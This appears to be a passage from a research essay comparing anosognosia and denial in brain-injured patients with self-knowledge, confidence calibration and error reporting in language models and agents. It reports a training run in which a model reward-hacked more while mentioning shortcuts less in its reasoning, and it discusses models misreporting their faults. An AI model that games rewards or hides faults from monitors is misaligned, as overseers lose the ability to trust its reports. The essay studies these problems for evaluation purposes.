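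Andrade and colleagues go further and propose that anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease results from a breakdown in one general system for monitoring errors. In a study they discuss, patients' unawareness of their memory loss was associated with poor monitoring of memory but not of movement, which seems to contradict the proposal. They reply that early Alzheimer's disease mostly affects memory, so patients have few movement errors to miss. This is reasonable for these patients but would not extend easily to stroke. The 76-year-old woman had failures of both limbs to notice, yet she knew that her left arm was paralysed and denied that her left leg was.

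### Knowledge that appears only in behaviour

Some patients deny their paralysis but, as Gainotti notes, act as if they knew they could not move the limb. In the MUNA's tray test, for example, a patient who says both hands work but lifts the tray with only the good one appears to be using information he does not report.

Clinicians call this implicit awareness. It may be less than a hidden belief, because a patient who has spent weeks with a paralysed arm could have formed a habit of lifting things with one hand. His behaviour shows that information about the paralysis affects what he does, but not that he could state that information if he were more willing.

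Emotional reactions provide similar evidence. Andrade and colleagues describe people with Alzheimer's disease who react emotionally to failure even though they don't recognise how badly they performed. Other patients acknowledge their deficits but show no concern and act inappropriately (anosodiaphoria). Andrade and colleagues suggest that damage to the error-monitoring system causes the explicit unawareness, while damage to emotional processing causes the lack of concern. They predict that patients with both kinds of damage will be the least able to learn from their errors. An interview alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a patient will use information about a deficit.

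### Not knowing and not wanting to know

A patient may also have the information and avoid it because it is painful. According to Gainotti, Babinski observed that some of his patients who seemed to ignore their paralysis had for years been very afraid of becoming paralysed. Gainotti also cites a patient who became more aware of his paralysis after watching himself on video, but found this so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions.

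Gainotti takes such cases as support for the view that patients deny a deficit because they can't tolerate the emotions it causes. The video case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because learning that one is paralysed would distress almost anyone, including a person whose earlier unawareness had nothing to do with self-protection.

*Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases* (Prigatano, Russell and Meites, 2024) compares two patients who both said their memory was normal for their age. One, a 72-year-old man, never changed his mind. The other, a 69-year-old woman, admitted after the examination that she had denied her difficulties out of anxiety.

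| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall of stories, out of 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Own rating of competence, 30 to 150 | 128 | 131 |
| Spouse's rating of competence | 98 | 119 |
| Concern about difficulties, rated by spouse, 0 to 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Anxiety or anger when discussing them, rated by spouse, 0 to 10 | 2 | 8 |

The man and the woman had similar memory scores and self-ratings, and both dismissed their failures during the tests. But compared with their spouses' ratings, the man overrated himself by 30 points and the woman by 12. They also behaved very differently at home when their memory came up. Prigatano and colleagues propose three signs of denial for relatives or clinicians to rate: the person becomes anxious or angry when discussing the problem, can still notice when they have upset someone, and actively resists feedback.

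They acknowledge that nobody has validated the scale. They derived it largely from these two patients, so it is unsurprising that it separates them. The patients also differed in other ways. The man took more than three times as long as the woman on a test of switching between numbers and letters, and he repeated the same mistake far more often on a card-sorting test. The woman's admission is also ambiguous because it came after several hours of testing, much of it on her plainly failing memory, and the tests may have confirmed what had been only a vague worry.

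Reports also depend on what people find acceptable to admit. Prigatano and colleagues cite a large study of people with dementia in which 81% of participants in India, 72% in Latin America and 64% in China were unaware of their memory problems. Unawareness was also more common among the most educated. An older study by Gainotti found more denial among patients who regarded illness as an imperfection. Differences in severity of illness could explain part of this pattern, but brain damage alone seems unlikely to produce it.

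The distinction affects treatment. *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment* (Prigatano, 2024) separates classic anosognosia, impaired self-awareness, denial of disability and denial of ability, and summarises different approaches to each. More information may help a patient who doesn't know about a deficit, but a frightened patient who already partly knows may need a different approach first.

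A model misreports when its report leaves out or contradicts information that affects its behaviour. This term is more neutral than motivated denial, which has no established counterpart in AI systems because nobody has shown that a model leaves out a fault to protect itself from distress. Training that rewards some statements more than others can be enough to cause misreporting. An unaware model has no usable information about the fault, so to show misreporting, researchers need evidence of what information the model uses.

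### Letting a model pass the question on

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models' metacognition without asking them how confident they were. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model could answer each hard question about science or general facts or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of getting the most correct answers as a team. Before the game, the model saw how the teammate had done on 50 similar questions.

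A model with access to its own confidence should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed on the ones it had got wrong. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

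Many of the 17 models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the relation was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, so earlier correctness accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions.

Correctness is a poor stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For models that reveal the probabilities of their possible answers, Ackerman therefore also measured entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out:

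entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model gives one option a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. Most of the models delegated more often when their entropy had been high in the earlier test, and the partial correlation for the best model was nearly 0.5.

These probabilities can't directly affect the model's choice, because the model computes them only at its last step. Ackerman infers that something earlier in the computation carries similar information and affects the choice. That is plausible, but a feature of the questions that the controls missed could instead make the answers more uncertain and delegation more likely. The method is also less useful for models that reason before they answer, because by the time they answer they usually put almost all the probability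 on one option.

A model can have such a signal and use it poorly. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate who had got every question right, and OpenAI's models had a particularly consistent bias towards answering themselves. An evaluator who looked only at how often these models delegated might conclude that they lacked the signal. Other models relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, though they were better than average at these. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

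Explanations were no more reliable. When the prompt allowed it, Claude Opus 4.1 gave unrequested reasons for its choices, but these often contradicted one another. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better, so current models may well have improved.

### Told that the last answer was wrong

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. The model saw a question from the earlier test with its answer removed, along with a message that the answer had been wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. To comply, it had to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said that the answer had been lost. The score was:

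(change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (100% − change rate when told "lost")

If a model changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 52% after being told its answers were wrong, it would score (52 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.4. The best models scored about half of the maximum. Only the OpenAI models GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that did not fit a simpler strategy, such as adding random noise. The OpenAI models' tendency not to delegate in the other game therefore did not reflect a general lack of information about their own answers.

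The low scores may not reflect a lack of such information either. A model that had no information about its earlier answer could pick one of the four options at random and would change its answer 75% of the time. All the models changed far less often than that. Ackerman suggests that they simulate themselves differently from the way people do. They may instead have predicted their earlier answer correctly and repeated it because it was still their best answer. The message was sometimes false, so repeating the answer would not always have been a mistake. This explanation would also fit the finding that models changed their answers more often when they had initially been uncertain.

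### A signal that researchers can read

Researchers can also look for a confidence signal directly, using a probe. They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, when it has read a question but not yet begun to answer. They then train a simple program to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right. A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

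Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights fitted to questions whose outcomes the researchers already know. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this method to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly.

A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct shows that the activations contain information related to correctness, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that could only tell geography from chemistry would have an AUROC of 0.81. Any model that understands the questions must represent their subject somewhere, so this score would not show whether the model takes its weakness in chemistry into account.

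Brain recordings have the same limitation, because electrodes detect a signal but don't show what the rest of the brain does with it. In Maier's study, damage had disrupted the early signal but patients could still report their errors, so accurate reporting did not require a normal early signal. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by altering the activations that the probe reads. If the model's stated confidence or its choices then change in the expected direction, the signal probably contributes to them. If nothing changes, the model may be using other information, or none. Ackerman inferred a signal without examining activations, and he names this kind of analysis as a way to identify it.

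### Training that changes what a model mentions

Training can make a model's reports less informative without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. It involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

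Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's main figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26%. The unmentioned ones would then have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

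In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But there were only two runs, both small, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures don't show what happened inside the model. It may have kept using the information that it was taking a shortcut but stopped writing it down, which would be misreporting. Or it may have learned to take shortcuts directly, without working them out first, in which case it may have had less to report. Clinicians face a similar problem in distinguishing denial from unawareness, though here a training signal, rather than fear, caused the model to stop reporting its shortcuts.

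In work published in late 2025, OpenAI trained a model to write a "confession" after its main answer, describing where it had failed to follow its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the score for the main answer. The confessions often described faults that the main answer had not mentioned, although the training made them only modestly more honest.

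This arrangement removes one reason to leave out a known fault, but it can't make a model confess to a fault it has no information about. A low rate of confession could therefore mean that the model is leaving out known faults, missing them or making few of them. A high rate doesn't show that the model can detect its faults, since a model that confessed after every task would never miss a real one. Maier's patients had to say "correct" after good responses as well as "wrong" after bad ones, and tests of a model's confessions should also check that it reports no fault when there was none.

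## Training patients and AI agents to foresee failure

OpenAI's confessions concern work that a model has already finished. Therapists and AI researchers have tried to train patients and models to expect failure while they can still avoid it. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' study, people who were better at noticing their errors were also better at predicting their scores, so practice at noticing errors might improve prediction too. To test this, researchers would have to train people to notice errors and measure whether their predictions improve.

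### Cooking with and without mistakes

Therapists disagree about whether people with severe brain injuries should make mistakes while they learn. In errorless learning, the therapist demonstrates each step and intervenes before the patient goes wrong, so the patient practises only correct actions. In error-based learning, patients make mistakes and learn to catch them. Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2013) set out a trial of the two methods in *Comparison of error-based and errorless learning*. They predicted that only error-based learning would make patients more aware of their deficits, because patients in errorless learning have no mistakes to reflect on.

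*Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of randomly assigning 54 adults to the two methods, 27 to each. Everyone had eight weekly 90-minute sessions at home with an occupational therapist. In the first four, they learned to cook a stir-fry, and in the last four they worked on something that mattered to them, such as running errands in a shopping centre.

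The error-based sessions covered all three stages of a task:

- Before cooking, patients went through the recipe, predicted the errors they might make at each step and planned how to avoid them.
- While cooking, they practised stopping to check their work. If a patient made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds, then gave a general prompt to stop and check, and only then a specific one.
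- Afterwards, they reviewed each step and chose strategies for next time.

In the first session, the therapist also made deliberate mistakes for the patient to correct.

About a week after the last session, patients baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette in their own kitchens without help. The error-based group averaged 36.3 errors and the errorless group 42.6, after adjustment for education and errors before training (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.0 to 11.7). The groups did not differ significantly when planning a route on a zoo map, a task less similar to the training.

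Ownsworth and colleagues measured self-awareness with a 17-item questionnaire that compares the patient's present abilities with those before the injury. A negative discrepancy score means the patient rated themselves more favourably than a caregiver did. After training, the average score was −5.8 in the error-based group and −10.1 in the errorless group. The interval for this difference, 0.1 to 8.6 points, barely excludes zero, and the researchers tested ten outcomes, including self-awareness, without correcting for the number of tests.

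Caregivers also rated the error-based group as more competent on another questionnaire, so the gap between the two ratings may have narrowed partly because the patients had become more capable.

Six months later, the scores were −7.2 and −6.3, and the groups no longer differed significantly. They converged mainly because the errorless group's gap had narrowed by almost four points. Error-based training may therefore have brought forward an improvement that would have happened anyway. The trial was too small to settle this, since it enrolled only 54 of the 135 participants the protocol called for, and 13 of those had dropped out by the six-month assessment.

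If the gain in self-awareness is real, practice with particular mistakes can improve general self-knowledge, at least for a while. Dockree and colleagues expected an effect in this direction. But we can't tell from the trial whether learning to notice errors improves prediction, because the patients practised both and the researchers measured neither separately. The questionnaire covers general abilities, and the cooking score counts the errors patients made, whether or not they foresaw or noticed them. Ownsworth and colleagues add that patients given error-based training had more practice at recalling the steps, which could have reduced their errors without making them more self-aware.

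### Four patients with paralysis

Unawareness of paralysis is a harder test for error-based training, since many of Kirsch's patients admitted that an action had failed and then predicted success again. Moro and colleagues tried such training in a 2015 pilot study of four patients who still had anosognosia in the chronic phase after a right-hemisphere stroke. The patients attempted actions, analysed their errors and discussed why they had failed. All four became more aware of their paralysis. The researchers concluded that this training may help patients recognise their deficit when they try to act, and sometimes improve their general awareness.

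The study had only four patients and no control group, so it can't show that the training caused the improvement. The other evidence is just as weak. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found nine treatment studies with 24 cases in total, and none was a randomised trial. Several of the studies used video. One patient became aware of her paralysis immediately and permanently after watching herself on video, while another improved dramatically but later relapsed.

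### Rewarding accurate confidence

AI researchers can run much larger training experiments. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method has become the leading way to make models' confidence more reliable.

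Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and then state its confidence. If q is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. A model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them, because a wrong answer never scores above zero and a right answer never scores below it.

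Damani and colleagues compared this confidence reward with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). The expected calibration error was 0.03 with the confidence reward and 0.37 without it, and the AUROC was 0.69 compared with 0.50. The gain in AUROC carried over to six other sets of questions on new subjects (0.68 compared with 0.50). The model made all its estimates after answering, so the experiment did not test whether it could predict failure beforehand.

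### Six attempts at the same task

In October 2026, Hathidara applied a similar reward to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, acting as an agent in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step, the agent chose an action and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

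If c is the stated confidence as a fraction and Y is 1 when the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward for confidence is:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

The agent does best on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84 on average, while saying 80% earns 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.48.

Hathidara trained the agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

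1. The agent attempts a task six times.
2. The outcome of each attempt becomes the label for every step in it, so an early estimate of 90% scores badly if the attempt later fails.
3. The program calculates how far each attempt's outcome and each step's confidence reward are above or below the average for the group. The sum of the two differences is the step's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model so that steps with a positive advantage become more likely and steps with a negative one less likely.

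Suppose two of the six attempts succeed, and consider one step from each. The average outcome is 0.33 and the average confidence reward is 0.71. (The example leaves out two smaller terms, one for giving the estimate in the right format and one that affects how spread out the estimates are.)

| Outcome | Stated confidence | Confidence reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 0.99 | +0.95 |
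| Success | 40% | 0.64 | +0.60 |
| Failure | 90% | 0.19 | −0.85 |
| Failure | 60% | 0.64 | −0.40 |
| Failure | 40% | 0.84 | −0.20 |
| Failure | 20% | 0.96 | −0.08 |

Successful steps earn the largest rewards, and failed steps the largest penalties, when the agent was confident. If all six attempts at a task fail, their outcomes are equal and only the confidence rewards differ, so the agent learns to give lower estimates for that task from the first step. It learns which tasks are hard this way, but not how a good attempt differs from a bad one, because it has no successful attempt to compare.

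### Which task will fail, and which attempt

An agent can score well on AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard. Suppose it attempts an easy task four times and succeeds three times, then attempts a hard task four times and succeeds once. Before training, it estimates a 50% chance of success for every attempt, so its AUROC is 0.5. After training, it estimates 75% for every attempt at the easy task and 25% for every attempt at the hard one, which raises its AUROC to 0.75.

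The four successes and four failures make 16 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in nine pairs, the two estimates are tied in six, and the failure has the higher estimate in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75. The estimates are also perfectly calibrated. But all the estimates within each task are the same, so the within-task AUROC for telling successful attempts from failed ones is 0.5. A supervisor could use these estimates to choose the easy task, but not to stop the one attempt at it that will fail.

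Hathidara therefore calculated the AUROC in several ways. The pooled score compares steps from all attempts at all tasks. The between-task score replaces each estimate with the agent's average for that task, which leaves only differences in difficulty. The within-task score compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. The table shows the results on 128 new ALFWorld tasks for the untrained agent, a control rewarded only for success and correct formatting, and agents trained with four versions of the confidence reward.

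| AUROC | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

The pooled scores rose with all four rewards, but the within-task score did not improve significantly with any of them. Before the experiment, Hathidara had chosen the within-task score over the first three steps as the main test, and no version passed it. He concludes that the agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

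The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Only tasks with both a success and a failure can contribute to the within-task score, and seven to 13 tasks qualified for both the untrained and the trained agent. For one of the rewards, the interval for the change runs from −0.184 to +0.059, so the agent could have become slightly better at spotting bad attempts. Another version did significantly better than the control, by 0.127, but on only five tasks.

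Training mainly changed how early the agent could tell the tasks apart. The untrained agent ranked them well after a few steps. But in a separate check, where Hathidara had it always give its most likely output, its first estimate was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. The trained agents' first estimates differed between tasks even before they had seen the result of any action. This is close to anticipatory awareness, though the agents may just be recognising hard tasks from their descriptions.

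How much the training helps a supervisor depends on how they use the agent's confidence estimates. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% before training to 56–66% after. But if a supervisor had let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it would have succeeded about 35 to 36% of the time, no better than the 36% before training. The agent did not become better at the tasks, succeeding in about 20% of attempts both before and after training.

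Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of this improvement could come from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts go on for longer, so only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful ones. Its average confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%.

Failed attempts last longer, which also distorts the AUROC over whole attempts. A rule that lowered its confidence by the same amount at every step, whatever happened, would have scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the trained agents' attempts, higher than the agents' own 0.74 to 0.80. Over the first three steps, the same rule scores about 0.5, so it can't explain the early gains.

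### TextWorld and WebShop

On TextWorld, the trained agent succeeded in 26.2% of attempts, up from 14.6%. In games where both agents had mixed results, its within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (95% interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three (0.010 to 0.130), apparently the improvement that was missing on ALFWorld. But across all the games with mixed results, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, which is still chance, and the control, which had no reward for accurate confidence, reached 0.517. Hathidara could not determine whether the gain came from the confidence reward or from more consistent formatting.

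The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded. Its success rate was 0.9% before training and 1.6% after, and only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure.

In an earlier experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts and got the best result on WebShop. The pooled AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld and from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld. But each game had only one recording, so the experiment couldn't separate hard tasks from bad attempts. A formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.799 on WebShop, and it beat the trained agent's confidence on TextWorld (0.855) and ALFWorld (0.787).

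### Does training one ability improve the other?

Neither the clinical studies nor the AI experiments show that learning to notice errors improves prediction. Hathidara rewarded the estimates at every step, including the first, so the first estimates improved because they were trained directly, not because learning transferred from later ones. Training also did not clearly improve the ability to spot bad attempts, so there was no clear gain that could have transferred to prediction.

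*CALIBER* comes closer to a test, but in the opposite direction. Its models gave one estimate of their chance of being right before reasoning and another after answering. The researchers rewarded the first estimate for matching the share of attempts at the same problem that were right, and the second for matching whether that answer was right. They compared these models with others they had trained to give only the second estimate, using their version of Damani's reward.

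| Model and questions | Calibration error, second estimate only → both | AUROC, second estimate only → both |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, maths | 0.092 → 0.028 | 0.753 → 0.806 |
| 7 billion parameters, science | 0.149 → 0.093 | 0.601 → 0.585 |
| 30 billion parameters, maths | 0.029 → 0.022 | 0.807 → 0.797 |
| 30 billion parameters, science | 0.130 → 0.025 | 0.618 → 0.731 |

*CALIBER* reports scores only for the estimate made after answering, so it can't show whether learning to judge answers improved prediction. Adding training in prediction seems to have made the models' later judgements better calibrated, including on science questions, which were not in the training. The effect on discrimination was mixed. The improvement in calibration may not be transfer from prediction to judgement, because the first estimate was still in the text when the model gave the second, and the model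 could have used it as a starting point.

Prediction was also harder to train. All attempts at a problem share the same target for the first estimate, so when a model gives similar estimates each time, the rewards hardly differ. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among these attempts, and the first estimates soon collapsed to a few values. The researchers had to train that estimate alone before adding the other rewards. When they swapped the two targets, the second estimate became less well calibrated for both model sizes on all three unfamiliar question sets, so the two estimates seem to need different feedback.

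Other training methods also affect a model's confidence differently at different stages of solving a problem. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three methods on maths problems. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own outputs, gave the most useful confidence before reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example solutions, gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among finished answers. After distillation, confidence could later become misleading, with the model more confident in worse answers. A model that predicts its success well before it starts can therefore still judge its work in progress poorly.

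## Designing an evaluation that separates the three abilities

To show that an agent has one of these abilities and lacks another, evaluators have to measure all three in the same agent on the same tasks. None of the AI experiments described so far combined a general self-rating with estimates made before, during and after each task. Evaluators could collect all of these in six steps, using coding tasks with hidden tests.

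### Six steps for one agent

| Step | What the agent does | What the step isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General self-rating | Before seeing any task, estimates what percentage it would pass of each type, such as bug fixes | General self-knowledge |
| 2. Advance estimate | Reads one task and estimates its chance of passing | Foresight about a particular task |
| 3. Accept or decline | Chooses whether to take the task, given a reward for passing and a penalty for failing | Use of foresight in a decision |
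| 4. Running error reports | Works on the task and logs any mistake it notices | Unprompted noticing |
| 5. After-the-fact estimate | Estimates the chance that its finished work passes | Judgement of one attempt |
| 6. New advance estimate | Reads a similar task and estimates its chance of passing | Carry-over from one attempt to the next prediction |

The general self-rating should use percentages, like the later estimates, to avoid the mismatch between questionnaires and tests in the patient studies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) similarly asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. Because the measured rates are uncertain, the researchers also calculated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. Suppose an agent's true pass rates for different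 types of task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and evaluators measure each rate on 20 tasks, which adds an error of about 10 points. Even a perfect self-rating would then correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.7.

The agent should give its advance estimate before it reasons or uses any tools, so that it can't base the estimate on a draft solution. The choice to accept or decline belongs in a separate conversation, because an estimate the agent has just written could influence the choice. Another copy of the agent should then attempt every task, including the declined ones, so that evaluators can tell whether the agent declined tasks it could have completed.

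The agent gets one instruction to report errors, at the start, and no reminders, since a reminder may prompt it to check its work. If evaluators also want running estimates, they should ask for them after a fixed number of steps. Kaddour and colleagues set their checkpoints at fractions of the run, but a supervisor can't do this during a live run because its length isn't yet known. Runs that finish early drop out of the later checkpoints, so comparisons between checkpoints should use only the runs that reached all of them.

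The last step needs a benchmark for how far the new estimate should move. Suppose the agent passes the second task of a pair 60% of the time after passing the first, and 30% of the time after failing it. If evaluators reveal the first result and the agent is well calibrated, its new estimates should average 30 points higher after a pass than after a failure. Some of that gap may come from the task descriptions, because similar tasks tend to be similarly hard. Evaluators can measure how much by collecting estimates from copies of the agent that skip the first task. If the copies' estimates differ by 20 points between the same two groups of second tasks, only the remaining 10 points have to come from the first attempt. Evaluators can also hide the first result to test whether the agent's own judgement of its work carries over to the new estimate, which is closer to what Kirsch and colleagues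 asked of stroke patients.

### Runs without questions

An agent that has to report its errors may check work that it would otherwise have submitted unchecked. Evaluators can test for this by having other copies attempt the same tasks without being asked any questions, then comparing the pass rates. They should also have a further set of copies each answer only one of the questions, because an early estimate that stays in the conversation can influence later ones.

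Testing whether the questions change the pass rate takes many attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, evaluators would need about 1,370 independent attempts with questions and as many without. They would need fewer if they used the same tasks in both conditions. If the questions do change the pass rate, the estimates describe the agent while it is being questioned, and it may behave differently in ordinary use.

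### Counting false alarms

As with confessions, an agent that always reports a mistake never misses one, so evaluators have to count false alarms too. Suppose three agents each take 100 steps and make a mistake in 10 of them:

| Agent | Mistakes it reports | Correct steps it reports as mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every step | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 points |
| Reports nothing | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0 points |
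| Reports selectively | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 50 points |

Only the selective agent can tell its mistakes from its correct steps, but nine of its 15 reports are still false alarms because mistakes are rare. A supervisor who has to investigate each report might find that too many false alarms.

Real models come close to both extremes. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers in Cacioli's tests, while five of the other 19 models kept at least 95% of theirs, right or wrong. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong but still kept and bet on all of them.

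Scoring the reports also requires knowing where the mistakes are. Reviewers can find many of them afterwards, and evaluators can plant others, for example by having a tool return a wrong result. But an agent that reports a planted error may only have noticed that something was odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in experiments on whether models can detect changes made to their internal activations. When the researchers left the activations alone and used an unusual prompt instead, four open models often reported a change to their activations. Evaluators who plant errors should therefore also plant harmless oddities, such as a correct result in a strange format, and count reports of those as false alarms.

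### What task difficulty predicts by itself

As Hathidara's results showed, an agent's estimates can look well informed just because they track task difficulty. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how well difficulty alone predicts failure. They scored each of 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by how often the same model failed that task. The scores used nothing that happened during the attempt, yet they reached an AUROC of 0.945. Among attempts at the same task, the scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

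An ordinary AUROC can't reveal this weakness, because almost all of its comparisons are between different tasks:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs of one passed and one failed attempt in which both attempts were at the same task. In one set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was about 0.07%, so raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 would have raised the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. With a single attempt per task, as in Kaddour's experiment, w is zero.

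The right difficulty baseline depends on the step. An advance estimate comes before there is any attempt to judge, so the useful comparison is with how hard the task is for agents in general. Evaluators can take that from other agents' results or predict it from the task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do the latter with a formula from exam scoring:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

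An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a task with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. Ge and colleagues first fit abilities and difficulties to past results, then train a simple regression to predict the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference solutions. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this method reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 0.79 when it used only the description. The description-only version is the fairer baseline for an agent that can't see the tests or the solution.

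Those figures pool many agents, so they partly reflect that strong agents pass more tasks than weak ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that this difference can keep an AUROC high even when the difficulty estimates are nearly useless. A fair comparison with one agent's advance estimates must use only that agent's results.

Exceptions to a pattern are especially informative. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on the topic would wrongly predict that the model will fail a question about him. In a coding evaluation, the equivalent would be tasks that the agent passes even though it usually fails tasks of that type.

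For error reports and after-the-fact estimates, evaluators can hold difficulty constant with a within-task AUROC, like Hathidara's. This measure requires both passes and failures on the same task, so hard tasks need many attempts. An agent that passes a task 10% of the time has a 47% chance of both passing and failing it at least once in six attempts, and a 65% chance in ten.

Any difficulty score in this comparison has to be the same for every attempt at a task. Scoring each attempt by the pass rate of the others, to keep its own result out of its score, gives passes lower scores than failures. If three of six attempts pass, each pass gets a score of 2/5 and each failure 3/5, and the within-task AUROC falls to zero purely because of the arithmetic.

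Evaluators should then report how much the agent's estimates add to the baseline. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, did this for signals from the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of models' reasoning on maths problems. A baseline that used only the problem and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the early signals raised it to 0.85, which would have looked impressive without the baseline. But the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the signals could have been worthless or quite useful.

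### Whether the agent predicts itself better than others do

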